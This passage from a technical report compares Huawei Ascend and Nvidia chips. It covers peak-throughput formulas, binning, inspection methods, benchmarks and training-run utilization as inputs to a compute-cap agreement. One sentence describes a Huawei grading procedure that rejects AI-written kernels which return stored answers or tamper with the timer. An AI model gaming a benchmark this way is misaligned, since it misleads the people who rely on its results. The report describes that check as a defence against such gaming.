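The formula does not give the 280 TFLOPS published for the Atlas 800I A2 chip. This chip is probably the version that CSET calls the 910B4, because it has the same number of cores, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Huawei's documents list the 910B4's clock as 1.5 GHz in some places and 1.65 GHz in others, for which the formula gives 261 and 287 TFLOPS.

A mix-up of units could explain the difference. At 1.65 GHz the chip does 287,232 billion operations per second, and converting this to trillions by dividing by 1,024 instead of 1,000 gives 280.5. The original 910 shows the same pattern. Its 32 cores at 1 GHz should reach 262 TFLOPS, but the usual figure is 256, which is exactly 262,144 divided by 1,024. If so, the 910B4's peak in ordinary units is 287 TFLOPS, 2.6% above the published figure.

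### Which operations belong in the total

For the original 910, Huawei counted only the matrix units' operations, but for the 910B it also counted those of the vector units. CSET suggests that Huawei changed its method because machine learning programs apparently could not use the original 910's vector units directly. On paper, the fastest version improved from 320 to 400 TFLOPS. With vector operations included, the original 910 would have reached 340, so a quarter of the apparent gain came from the change in counting.

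The size of this correction is uncertain. CSET attributes 40 of the 910B's 400 TFLOPS to vector operations, with 20 coming from the change in counting and 20 from a second vector unit in each core. But if the matrix unit stayed the same size, only 512 of the 8,704 operations in CSET's formula come from the vector units, or about 24 TFLOPS. Vector operations therefore account for between 6% and 10% of the peak.

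An equivalence ratio has to count the same operations for both chips. Nvidia's figure of 989 TFLOPS for the H100 covers only the tensor cores, which are the chip's matrix units. Counting only matrix units, the 24-core 910B peaks at 354 TFLOPS, not 376.

The same difference in counting may explain why published peaks for the 910C disagree. Suppose the chip has 50 cores, as in the early documentation. At 1.85 GHz, their matrix units alone would reach 757.8 TFLOPS, exactly the total in *Ascend to Science*. Adding the vector units gives 805 TFLOPS, close to the "up to 800" from Tom's Hardware. At 1.8 GHz, the matrix and vector units together would reach 783 TFLOPS, and 384 chips would reach 301 PFLOPS, close to the 300 in Xu's keynote. Other combinations of core count and clock speed can produce the same numbers, so these matches don't prove the explanation. If it is right, the 910C's ratio to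 the H100 should be 0.77, the lowest published value, because only that figure leaves out vector operations.

### Working out the clock speed of the Ascend 950

Huawei's figures for the Ascend 950 are detailed enough to separate the matrix units' throughput from the vector units'. The matrix units run twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, but the total peak of the 36-core version less than doubles, from 547 to 1,034 TFLOPS, evidently because the vector units contribute the same amount in both formats. The increase of 487 TFLOPS is therefore the matrix units' FP16 peak, and the remaining 60 TFLOPS, or 11% of the FP16 total, come from the vector units.

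If each matrix unit still does 8,192 operations per cycle, 487 TFLOPS from 36 cores implies a clock of 1.65 GHz. The vector units then add 1,024 operations per core per cycle. These values reproduce the peaks of all three versions:

| Active cores | FP16 (TFLOPS) | FP8 (TFLOPS) | 4-bit (TFLOPS) | FP16, matrix units only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 425 | 804 | 1,561 | 378 |
| 32 | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 433 |
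| 36 | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 487 |

The agreement across nine published numbers shows that Huawei calculated them with one formula, but not that the chips run at 1.65 GHz in a data center. A matrix unit twice as large at half the clock speed would produce the same table, although that would be an odd change from earlier generations.

A peak figure can be misleading without a statement of which operations are counted. The 32-core version with vector operations counted and the 36-core version without them both come to about 486 TFLOPS, so an inspector cannot identify the chip from this number alone.

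### One product name, several chips

If a manufacturing defect affects only one core of a chip, the manufacturer can disable that core and sell the chip as a slower version, a practice called binning. This lets the manufacturer use chips it would otherwise throw away. Binning is especially valuable to Huawei because its supplier, SMIC, appears to have low yields and limited capacity for advanced chips.

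Huawei's product pages show that chips with the same name, Ascend 950DT, have different peaks. The Atlas 650E server contains eight of them, with a total FP16 peak of 3.40 PFLOPS, or 425 TFLOPS each. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD contains 64, with a total of 31.1 PFLOPS, or 486 TFLOPS each. The server therefore uses the 28-core version and the SuperPoD the 32-core version. The 36-core version, also called the Ascend 950DT, has a peak of 547 TFLOPS. An Ascend 950DT can count as 0.43, 0.49 or 0.55 H100-equivalents, depending on the version.

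According to Lockwood, the 950PR also comes in 28-core and 32-core versions. Huawei sells the 28-core version on the Atlas 350 accelerator card. Epoch AI rates the 950PR at 0.51 H100-equivalents, based on the rounded figure of 1 PFLOPS in FP8. The detailed figures give 0.41 for the 28-core version and 0.46 for the 32-core version. At an estimated production of 750,000 chips, these lower ratings would reduce the 950PR's contribution to Huawei's 2026 total from 379,000 H100-equivalents to between 305,000 and 348,000.

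Older names are also unreliable. CSET found five models of the first-generation Ascend 910. Huawei called one of them the Ascend 910 B, with a space, and called the second generation the Ascend 910B, without one. Huawei also appears to have reduced the 910B1 from 25 cores to 24 without changing its name. A treaty schedule would have to identify chips by part number and number of active cores, and the parties would need to update it whenever Huawei introduced a new version.

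Binning also affects how to interpret speed tests. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, benchmarked the 950PR's arithmetic and memory. If a test of a 950PR measured 400 TFLOPS in FP16, the chip would be at 94% of its peak with 28 cores but 82% with 32, so nobody could tell how well the software had used the hardware without knowing the core count.

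### Whether a 910C is one device or two

The Ascend 910C has two compute dies in one package, each with roughly the performance of a 910B. A declaration of 1,000 devices could therefore mean either 1,000 packages (about 770 H100-equivalents, counting only matrix operations) or 1,000 dies (half as much).

This ambiguity may have misled CSET. It interpreted the drop from 50 cores to 24 in the 910C's documentation as a sign that Huawei had reduced the chip to the 910B's level, perhaps because of manufacturing problems. But the 910Cs in Xu's keynote have a peak of 781 TFLOPS each, which 24 cores could reach only at 3.7 GHz, about twice the clock speed of a 910B. The later documents may have described one die instead of the whole package.

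Nvidia's names cause similar confusion. Xu said a Huawei system with 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144. The 144 refers to dies, and Nvidia puts two in each package. The Ascend 950DT also has two compute dies, so Xu compared Huawei packages with Nvidia dies. Counting either packages or dies for both companies would have doubled his ratio.

A treaty could avoid the problem by rating either the die or the package and using that unit in every declaration. Inspectors would have to check that the software uses the same unit, because if a driver lists each die as a separate device, an inspector who counts devices on a screen will find twice as many as one who counts packages in a server.

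### What physical inspection can establish

An inspector who does not trust the documents can open a chip. A teardown shows how many compute dies and memory stacks the package contains, which is enough to distinguish a 910C from a 910B. Microscope photographs of a die show its cores as repeated blocks. On the original 910, each core occupies 5.7 square millimeters of a 456-square-millimeter die, so the 32 cores fill about 40% of it.

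Such a photograph could show which of CSET's two explanations is correct for why the 910B has only 20 to 25 active cores. Huawei may have kept a 32-core die and disabled the cores that did not work, or it may have designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more chips from each wafer. In CSET's example, removing six cores and changing nothing else would raise dies per wafer from 120 to 131. The difference matters for a cap because a chip with 32 physical cores might have unused capacity, while a chip with 25 would have little or none.

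A photograph of the die gives only an upper limit on the number of working cores, because a disabled core generally looks the same as a working one. It also can't show the clock speed, which depends on voltage, cooling and firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip). Preparing a die for photography destroys the chip, so inspectors could examine only a few samples and would need another method to show that the remaining chips were the same.

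Reading the chip's settings through its driver is faster and leaves the chip intact. The driver can report the version, number of enabled cores and current clock speed of every chip in a data center. But Huawei writes this software and the chip's owner installs it, so a party that wanted its chips to count for less could alter the readout. The method is therefore useful mainly for finding honest mistakes and checking that declarations are consistent.

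Timing tests rely less on the manufacturer's claims. An inspector can run a chain of operations that takes a known number of cycles, time it with an independent clock and calculate the chip's clock frequency. The inspector can also run the same work on more and more cores to find how many are active. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of this second test on their 24-core 910B, using a matrix multiplication of an unusual, elongated shape. With their own kernel, the time fell from 881.7 microseconds on one core to 63.8 microseconds on 24.

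The same experiment shows how timing can give the wrong number of cores. Huawei's standard library used only one core for this multiplication, so a tester who relied on it would have seen no benefit from the other 23. Even with the better kernel, 24 cores were only 13.8 times as fast as one, because coordinating them takes time, and a tester who inferred the number of cores from that speedup would have counted 14. A good test would have to give each core independent work and check that each one completed it.

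Tests can also uncover features that Huawei has not documented. Wang and colleagues measured how many instructions can queue for an Ascend vector unit and found 32, then allowed for twice as many in their program to be safe. But they used Huawei's profiling tool, so an inspector who suspected Huawei of concealment would have to repeat the measurement by other means.

Like any speed test, timing gives only a lower limit on peak performance, because the firmware may disable cores or reduce the clock speed during the test. Suppose a photograph shows 25 cores and a timing test finds 20. The other five may be defective, or the manufacturer may have disabled them, either permanently by burning a fuse on the chip or in firmware, which an update could reverse. To find the highest possible clock speed, inspectors would need to control the firmware, power supply and cooling so that they could raise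 the clock speed until the chip began to make errors. Few manufacturers would agree to that for a current product.

### How large the remaining error is

The size of the error in peak performance depends on what the parties have already settled. The table uses the FP16 figures above.

| Open question | Chip | Possible peak (TFLOPS) | Highest above lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and rounding | 910B4 | 280–287 | 3% |
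| Whether vector operations count | 950DT, 36 cores | 487–547 | 12% |
| Which version it is | 950DT | 425–547 | 29% |
| Which version it is | 910B | 280–400 | 43% |
| Whether a device is a die or a package | 910C | 379–758 | 100% |

The parties could specify in an agreement how to count vector operations and dies, without any inspection. Identifying the chip's version requires a part number and a count of active cores, which timing tests can check on a sample of chips. After that, an error of about 3% in the peak performance figure is realistic for a chip that runs as declared.

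Hidden capacity could make the error much larger. If a 910B4 rated at 280 TFLOPS had 25 working cores and firmware that could run them at 1.85 GHz, its true peak would be 403 TFLOPS, or 44% more. Huawei has little reason to hold back working cores today, since it has trouble making enough good chips and can charge more for the faster versions. It would have a reason to do so if a cap counted each slower chip as less capacity than a faster one.

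## Controlled tests: what the same computation achieves on each chip

The simplest way to measure delivered throughput is to time the same operation on both chips, usually matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. The test needs only one chip of each kind, so it leaves out the network and the faults that slow a large training run.

### The roofline limit

The roofline limit is the highest speed an operation can reach once memory bandwidth is taken into account. Suppose an operation requires W arithmetic operations and moves Q bytes to or from memory, on a chip with peak performance P and memory bandwidth B. The arithmetic takes at least W / P seconds and the transfers take at least Q / B seconds. A good program does both at the same time, so the total is at least the longer of the two. Dividing W by that time gives the limit:

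attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × (W / Q)

A computation has to wait for memory if W / Q, the number of operations it performs per byte, is below P / B, the chip's balance. The H100's balance is about 295, as calculated earlier. *SGEMM-cube* gives about 213 for the original Ascend 910, also called the 910A, and 153 for the A100, the H100's predecessor. The table applies the formula to a computation that performs 100 operations per byte.

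| Chip | Peak (TFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Limit at 100 operations per byte (TFLOPS) | H100-equivalents by peak | H100-equivalents at 100 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910A | 256 | 1.20 | 120 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 204 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 335 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The A100's ratio to the H100 almost doubles, although both chips use CUDA and the calculation assumes perfect software for each.

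For multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix in 16-bit arithmetic, *Ascend to Science* gives:

operations per byte = MNK / (MK + KN + 2MN)

Multiplying two square matrices involves a number of operations per byte equal to a quarter of their width. Matrices 4,096 numbers wide therefore give 1,024 operations per byte, well above the ratio of peak compute to memory bandwidth on any of these chips. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers gives only about one operation per byte, which limits the 910B, with its bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, to 1.6 TFLOPS, or about half a percent of its peak. *Ascend to Science* measured 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOPS for operations of this kind in 32-bit arithmetic.

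The roofline limit assumes that the chip fetches the next block of data while it computes with the current one. Nvidia's recent chips have hardware that helps with this, but on an Ascend chip the program has to schedule every transfer itself. *SGEMM-cube* measured the effect on a 910A. Its method builds each 32-bit multiplication from three 16-bit ones, so its ceiling is a third of the chip's peak, or 85.3 TFLOPS. On the same chip and with the same calculation, the program reached 41.7 TFLOPS (49% of the ceiling) when it fetched and computed in turn, and 65.3 TFLOPS (77%) when it did both at once.

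### Large matrices

Ascend chips come close to their peak on large matrix multiplications. The table's H100 figures come from *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), a study for SemiAnalysis, and its Ascend figures come from *Ascend to Science*.

| Chip | Format | Peak (TFLOPS) | Achieved (TFLOPS) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B, 20 cores | FP16 | 295 | 259 | 88% |
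| Ascend 910C, one die | FP16 | 379 | 324 | 86% |
| Nvidia H100 | BF16 | 989 | 720 | 73% |
| Nvidia H100 | FP8 | 1,979 | 1,280 | 65% |

The Ascend peaks here count only the matrix units. With vector operations included, the 910B's peak would be 313 TFLOPS, and it would have reached 83% of that. In Huawei's own test, reported in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, one die reached a similar 77% to 83% of its peak in INT8, an 8-bit integer format. The multiplications used at most 327 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, far below what the die can provide, so memory bandwidth did not limit them.

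If both dies of a 910C sustained this speed together, the chip would deliver 648 TFLOPS and count as 0.90 of an H100, compared with 0.77 by peak. The utilization ratio would be about 1.17 in the Ascend's favor. This is weak evidence for a general advantage, because the two teams ran separate tests. But it suggests that CANN's immaturity slows large matrix multiplication only a little, and Huawei has good reason to tune that operation first.

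The timing method can change the result by more than the difference between two chips. Patel and colleagues used matrix sizes from the training of Meta's Llama 70B, filled the matrices with random numbers, cleared the chip's cache between runs and took the median time. They criticized a popular benchmark that made an AMD chip look almost as fast as the H100 by skipping the cache clearing and reporting the fastest run. The numbers in the matrices also affect speed, because power limits constrain AI chips and multiplying zeros takes less power. In *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026), a program that effectively multiplied zeros ran 5% above the highest speed measured for the MI250X with ordinary data.

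*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful procedure that Huawei developed to grade AI-written kernels on Ascend chips. It runs heavy work first so that the clock speed settles, clears the cache, times each kernel separately and compares the result with a hardware limit calculated for that case. It also rejects kernels that return stored answers or tamper with the timer. These checks catch kernels that appear faster than they are, but not kernels that are deliberately slow.

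### Matrix shape and library

Performance falls sharply on matrices whose shapes suit the chip less well. Zhou and colleagues, some of whom work at Huawei, timed a 24-core 910B on about 80,000 matrix shapes typical of recommendation systems. Huawei's standard library averaged 71.5 TFLOPS, or 19% of the chip's 376 TFLOPS peak. Huawei's basic kernel templates averaged 55.8 TFLOPS without tuning. AdaptCore, the team's own system for choosing a kernel to suit each shape, averaged 91.0 TFLOPS, or 24% of peak.

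The roofline limit helps separate how much of this shortfall comes from the chip and how much from the software. The table applies the limit to two of the shapes, using the published times.

| Multiplication | Operations per byte | Roofline limit (TFLOPS) | Huawei's library (TFLOPS) | AdaptCore (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 × 16,991 by 16,991 × 688 | 605 | 376 | 89 | 263 |
| 3 × 87,087 by 87,087 × 256 | 3 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

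The hardware allows the first multiplication to run at the chip's full peak, so the library's 24% was due to software. AdaptCore raised it to 70%. The largest gain came from rearranging one matrix so that its rows lined up with the 512-byte blocks the chip reads efficiently from memory. Fetching data ahead of time gave most of the remaining gain.

The second multiplication is the elongated one from the core-counting test described earlier, in which Huawei's library used a single core. The library was 22 times slower than AdaptCore, but AdaptCore itself reached only 0.6% of peak, and no program could exceed 1.3%. A low share of peak is therefore poor evidence of bad software unless the tester also calculates the roofline limit.

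Even the size of AdaptCore's improvement depends on the averaging method. Its average throughput was 27% higher than the library's, but its average speedup across individual matrix shapes was 85%. The largest speedups came on very elongated matrices, which run slowly on either program and so add little to average throughput. Two parties could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about the ratio if they weighted the shapes differently.

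Zhou and colleagues did not time the same shapes on an Nvidia chip, so their 19% cannot be turned into a utilization ratio. Nvidia's chips also slow down on awkward shapes. *GPU-Portable Real-Space Density Functional Theory Implementation on Unified-Memory Architectures* (2025) found that Nvidia's GH200 reached about 99% of its peak on square matrices but lost about 20 TFLOPS when the width was just above or below a power of two. AMD's MI300A lost about as much. Speed on Nvidia chips also depends on the library. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) found that 4-bit multiplication on a B300 reached less than a third of peak with kernels built from Nvidia's CUTLASS templates and about half with Nvidia's standard library.

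### Two chips with the same peak

The Ascend 910B3 and one version of the A100 have almost identical peak throughput (313 and 312 TFLOPS) and memory bandwidth (1.60 and 1.56 terabytes per second), so an equivalence ratio based on either specification would be close to 1. *ASCSPMM* (Li et al.) compares the two chips on sparse matrices, in which most of the numbers are zero. A program can skip the zeros, but it must then gather the remaining data from scattered places in memory, which suits neither chip's matrix units.

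The team tested two Ascend programs, its own AscSpMM and the earlier NeutronSparse, against three programs for the A100. The table gives the 910B3's speed relative to the A100's for each pair of programs, averaged over 48 cases. The second row is calculated from AscSpMM's average speedup of 19.9 times over NeutronSparse.

| Program on the 910B3 | cuSPARSE (Nvidia's library) | Sputnik | Magicube |
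|---|---|---|---|
| AscSpMM | 5.82 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| NeutronSparse | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The ratio between two chips with equal peak specifications varies by a factor of 100. A Chinese negotiator could cite NeutronSparse and Magicube to argue that an Ascend is worth a seventeenth of an A100, while an American negotiator could cite AscSpMM and cuSPARSE to argue that it is worth almost six A100s.

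Comparing the best program on each chip gives a ratio of 1.16, which is much closer to the ratio of peaks. But Li and colleagues wrote the Ascend program themselves and used existing A100 programs without modifying them. They did not test some newer GPU programs they mention, such as FlashSparse and Acc-SpMM, and a faster one could bring the ratio below 1. Wang and colleagues also found that Ascend code had large room for improvement. Their sparse program was on average 13 to 21 times as fast as the best earlier Ascend code, depending on number format and matrix width.

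Sparse multiplication is important for analyzing graphs but is a small part of most language models. AscSpMM's highest throughput was 17.6 TFLOPS, less than 6% of the chip's peak, so these tests are weak evidence of how well either chip runs dense multiplication.

### An encryption task

*AscendFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 910B3 with the PCIe version of the H100, which is slower than the version this report uses as its unit. The task was bootstrapping, a step in fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Bootstrapping refreshes an encrypted value so that further calculations are possible.

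The H100's peak for 8-bit integer matrix multiplication is 2.56 times the 910B3's. But the 910B3 took 7.85 times as long to finish the task, 189 milliseconds against the H100's 24. Before the team tuned its program, the 910B3 took 870 milliseconds, 36 times as long as the H100.

The main mathematical transform spends about two-thirds of its time outside the matrix units, on steps such as splitting 32-bit integers into bytes and reassembling the results exactly. The vector units do these steps, and the H100's peak rate for 32-bit integer addition is 5.55 times the 910B3's. The Ascend also has to send intermediate results through main memory whenever work passes between its matrix and vector units, while an Nvidia program can often keep them on the chip.

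Language models rarely need exact arithmetic on large integers, so 7.85 would be a poor ratio for comparing the chips on AI work. The slow exchange of data between matrix and vector units is more relevant, because language models also alternate between matrix multiplications and simpler operations on rows of numbers. But they do far more matrix arithmetic between exchanges, so the delay slows them less.

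### AMD's MI300X in 2024

AMD, which has full access to advanced manufacturing, had a similar gap between advertised and achieved speed. Its MI300X went on sale in late 2023 with better specifications than the H100, including a third more peak performance and 58% more memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues spent five months testing both chips, with help from AMD and Nvidia engineers.

| BF16 matrix multiplication | AMD MI300X | Nvidia H100 | Ratio |
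|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance (TFLOPS) | 1,307 | 989 | 1.32 |
| Achieved (TFLOPS) | 620 | 720 | 0.86 |
| Share of peak | 47% | 73% | 0.65 |

In FP8, the MI300X achieved 990 TFLOPS and the H100 1,280, for a ratio of 0.77. The MI300X results were better than AMD's public software delivered, because the team used a special build that an AMD engineer had prepared by hand and that took about five hours to compile. For a time, one of two PyTorch functions for the same multiplication was slower than the other, because it called an older AMD library that nobody had optimized for the chip.

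Shortly before publication, AMD sent another experimental build. With the November build, the MI300X had been slower than the H100 at training all four language models tested on a single server. With the December build, it was faster on two of them, Llama 3 8B and a shortened Llama 3 70B. Patel and colleagues argued that readers should judge the chips by their public software, since few customers would install an unfinished build. That is sensible advice for a buyer, but negotiators of an agreement to limit what a state can do with its chips would have to consider the faster build, because a national laboratory could use it.

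Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) report in *AMD 2.0* that AMD put more effort into its software after the article appeared. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that SemiAnalysis originally gave AMD a "0% chance" of closing the gap with Nvidia, but considered its chances much better by 2025. Measurements in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* are consistent with that. The MI300A, a smaller chip from the same family as the MI300X, reached 1,080 TFLOPS in FP8 with AMD's current library, more than the MI300X had managed in 2024.

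Software may not explain the whole gap. SemiAnalysis found that the MI300X and the H100 each run at different speeds in FP16 and BF16, although each chip's specified speed is the same for both formats. It also describes AI chips as always limited by power. If the MI300X cannot draw enough power to keep all its arithmetic units busy, better kernels will close only part of the gap.

### From one operation to a whole model

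A single-operation test gives the same result whether the chip's owner has eight chips or 80,000. It also sets a rough ceiling for a whole model, because training adds slower operations and communication to the matrix multiplications. A complete program can run well below that ceiling. On the MI300A, a program for solving linear equations, whose main step is FP16 matrix multiplication, ran at 61% of the speed the multiplication reached alone. Gains also shrink in a complete program: Zhou and colleagues found that their kernels sped up single multiplications by 85% on average, but five recommendation models by only 9% to 48%.

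A test on one chip cannot measure how fast chips communicate, which can change the comparison between them. The MI300X and the H100 have almost the same advertised bandwidth for exchanging data within a server, 448 and 450 gigabytes per second. But an MI300X reaches that total only when it sends data to the other seven chips at once. Any two MI300Xs exchange data at just 64 gigabytes per second, while two H100s can use the full 450. When Patel and colleagues had 32 chips combine their results over a network, as chips must during training, the MI300Xs ran at half the H100s' speed for typical message sizes.

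The ceiling is still useful for checking claims about training. If an H100 reaches 73% of its peak on large BF16 matrix multiplications, a training run in the same format should have an MFU below 73%. A higher reported figure would mean that the developers had better kernels, used a lower peak in the calculation, or made a mistake.

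## Reports from training runs: utilization on Ascend and Nvidia clusters

Developers of large language models often publish one utilization figure for a whole training run. The figure reflects network delays and idle time, which a single-chip test does not, so it is better evidence of what a cluster delivers. But developers calculate it in different ways, and switching methods can change the result as much as switching between Ascend and Nvidia chips.

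### One run in numbers

*Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, contains the numbers for a simple example. Its largest model has 6 billion parameters, and four H100s trained it at about 45,000 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter, each token needs 36 billion operations, so:

MFU = (45,000 × 36 billion) / (4 × 989 trillion) = 41%

The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, ran at 664,000 tokens per second on the same four chips, but the same calculation gives an MFU of only 16%. The medium-sized models reached about 50%. The chips and the team were the same, so comparing MFU between Ascend and Nvidia means little unless the models are similar in size.

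The models being compared should also be of similar type. Several of the runs below trained mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. MoE models usually have a lower MFU because their experts are on different chips and tokens have to be sent between them.

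### Choices that change the figure

The rule of six operations per parameter leaves out attention. For training, *CCL-Bench 1.0* adds 12 × L × H × Q × S operations per token, where L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, Q the size of a head and S the length of the text in tokens. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, reports that attention accounts for 10–15% of all operations on short texts and 69% on texts of 64,000 tokens.

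The CCL-Bench formula counts every pair of tokens, but a language model relates each token only to earlier ones, which is about half the pairs. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei and Zhejiang University, counts only that half. If attention made up 69% of the full count, halving it would lower MFU by about a third. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves attention out because it made up only about 2% of operations in the main phase of training. *ForgeTrain* (2026) uses one exact count for both Ascend chips and H100s, the safest method for a comparison.

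Reported utilization also depends on whether recomputed work is counted. A chip that recomputes all its intermediate results performs eight operations per parameter instead of six, so counting all eight raises the figure by a third. Sun and colleagues recomputed 47 of the 51 layers in a 505-billion-parameter MoE model and correctly left this work out of their MFU of 19.1%. With it included, their chips were running at about 25% of peak.

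The peak used to calculate utilization depends on the number format. In Nvidia's own tests, the Chinese MoE model DeepSeek-V3 trained at 368 TFLOPS per H100, with much of the arithmetic in FP8. Developers can divide this figure by the H100's 16-bit peak or by its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.

Developers use different peaks even for the same number format. Sun and colleagues use about 353 TFLOPS for each die of the Ascend 910C, which 24 cores would reach at 1.8 GHz, counting only their matrix units. *Ascend to Science* gives 379 TFLOPS. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) calculates the utilization of its H100s twice, once from the datasheet peak of 989 TFLOPS and once from 794.5 TFLOPS, the highest achievable matrix multiplication speed according to an engineering handbook.

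Finally, developers choose which hours to include when they report utilization. Beam's 21% is for steady running. Processing all 23.8 trillion tokens on 6,144 chips took 21.9 days, however, and with 23.4 billion active parameters this works out to 287 TFLOPS per chip, or 13% of peak. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, with a median wait of almost 10 minutes before the first new step and another 34 minutes before utilization returned to 90% of normal. The cluster also spent 1.7 days on other work.

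| Choice | Run | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 16-bit peak | DeepSeek-V3 on H100s | 19% | 37% |
| Datasheet peak or achievable speed | *Deep Ignorance* on H100s | 56% | 70% |
| 379 or 353 TFLOPS per die | 505B model on Ascend 910Cs | 17.8% | 19.1% |
| Without or with recomputed work | 505B model on Ascend 910Cs | 19% | 25% |
| All 21.9 days or steady running | Beam on B300s | 13% | 21% |

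### Comparing tokens instead

Most of these choices drop out if both chips train the same model:

delivered equivalence ratio = tokens per second per Ascend chip / tokens per second per H100

This formula doesn't require peak specifications or a count of operations. The parties would still have to set the text length, the number of chips and the permitted number formats, and check that the models in both runs learned equally well from the same data.

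Sun and colleagues provide the Ascend half of such a comparison. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a public model from Alibaba, on eight 910Cs. With their own software, the chips processed 50,140 tokens per second, or about 6,270 each, on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Anyone with eight H100s could train the same model with the same settings and divide one throughput by the other to get the delivered ratio. That ratio would apply only to small clusters, because eight chips need far less communication than thousands.

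The large runs all trained different models, so comparing them requires a rougher method. Multiplying tokens per second per chip by six times the number of active parameters gives an estimate of throughput, which can be expressed in TFLOPS and calculated the same way for every run. The estimate omits attention, so it understates throughput more for models trained on long texts.

### Huawei's two large runs

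Huawei's largest dense model with a published MFU is Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters in 94 layers. The company trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. According to *Pangu Ultra* (2025), the engineers cut the idle time between pipeline stages from 30% to 7%, mainly by giving each chip several small groups of layers instead of one large group. They reached an MFU of about 43%, then raised it to over 52% by merging small operations into larger kernels and overlapping computation with communication.

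Huawei gives neither the peak it used to calculate utilization nor the number of tokens processed per second. Its description of the cluster, with eight chips per server and 64 gigabytes of memory per chip, fits the 910B, whose published peaks range from 280 to 400 TFLOPS. An MFU of 52% could therefore mean 146 to 208 TFLOPS per chip. The dates of the run would narrow this range, because the training needed about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 73 days of uninterrupted running at the higher throughput and 104 days at the lower.

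Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) gives a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 30.0% and a throughput of 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000 Ascend chips, or about 243 tokens per second per chip. At six operations per active parameter per token, each chip delivers about 57 TFLOPS.

These numbers are inconsistent under the simple rule that Beam's developers used. If 57 TFLOPS were 30.0% of the peak, the peak would be 190 TFLOPS, far below that of any 910B. Huawei must have counted between 1.5 and 2.1 times as many operations per token as the rule gives, depending on the version of the chip. Attention and an extra layer that predicts a further token during training probably explain part of the difference. Under the simple rule, the MFU of Pangu Ultra MoE was between 14% and 20%.

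Huawei's reported improvement in MFU is more reliable than the MFU figures themselves. An earlier setup reached 18.9% MFU and 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips. In the later setup, MFU was 59% higher and throughput per chip was 60% higher, so Huawei evidently calculated MFU the same way both times. Outsiders can therefore believe that the software became much faster, but they can't tell how close it came to the chip's limit.

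Huawei also designed the model for the chip. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 designs on the 910B and chose the one with the best combined speed in training and use. They recommend matrix dimensions in multiples of 256, which divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that an Ascend matrix unit multiplies. A developer would do the same on any hardware. Beam's developers, for example, chose their attention head size partly to suit the available Nvidia kernels. But a model that one side fitted to its own chip would be a poor reference workload for an agreement.

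### Nvidia runs of similar type

The table compares the Ascend runs with Nvidia runs published in 2025 and 2026 and includes each developer's own MFU figure where there is one. For DeepSeek-V3, it uses the H100's 16-bit peak because the Ascend chips in these runs have no FP8 mode.

| Model | Type | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135B | Dense | 8,192 Ascend | 52% |
| 7B model, Sun and colleagues | Dense | 64 Ascend 910C | 48% |
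| *Deep Ignorance* | Dense | 128 H100 | 56% |
| *Neurograf v1*, medium-sized models | Dense | 4 H100 | about 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718B | MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% |
| 505B model, Sun and colleagues | MoE | 384 Ascend 910C | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | MoE | H100 | 37% |
| Beam, 501B, steady running | MoE | 6,144 B300 | 21% |

Ascend and Nvidia chips appear to reach about the same utilization on dense models. Dividing Pangu Ultra's 52% by the two Nvidia figures gives ratios of 0.92 and 1.04. Huawei's result is more impressive than these ratios suggest, because keeping Pangu Ultra's 8,192 chips busy is much harder than keeping the 4 or 128 chips in the Nvidia runs busy.

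The 48% utilization that Sun and colleagues report for the smaller dense run warrants more caution, because it implies about 64 billion operations per token, while the simple rule gives only about 42 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their model has extra parts that predict several tokens ahead. Training these parts is real work, but a developer who judged the chips by tokens per second would see less of a benefit. The same chips reached only 36% on this model with Megatron, a widely used training framework that started at Nvidia.

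Among the MoE models, Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, are the closest match. Their MFU figures are 30% and 37% respectively, a ratio of 0.81. But the Megatron Core figure for DeepSeek-V3 presumably includes attention, which usually accounts for 10–15% of operations. Without attention, an H100 delivers about 320 TFLOPS, or 32% of its peak. Pangu Ultra MoE reached 14–20% on the same basis, so the utilization ratio falls to between 0.44 and 0.63.

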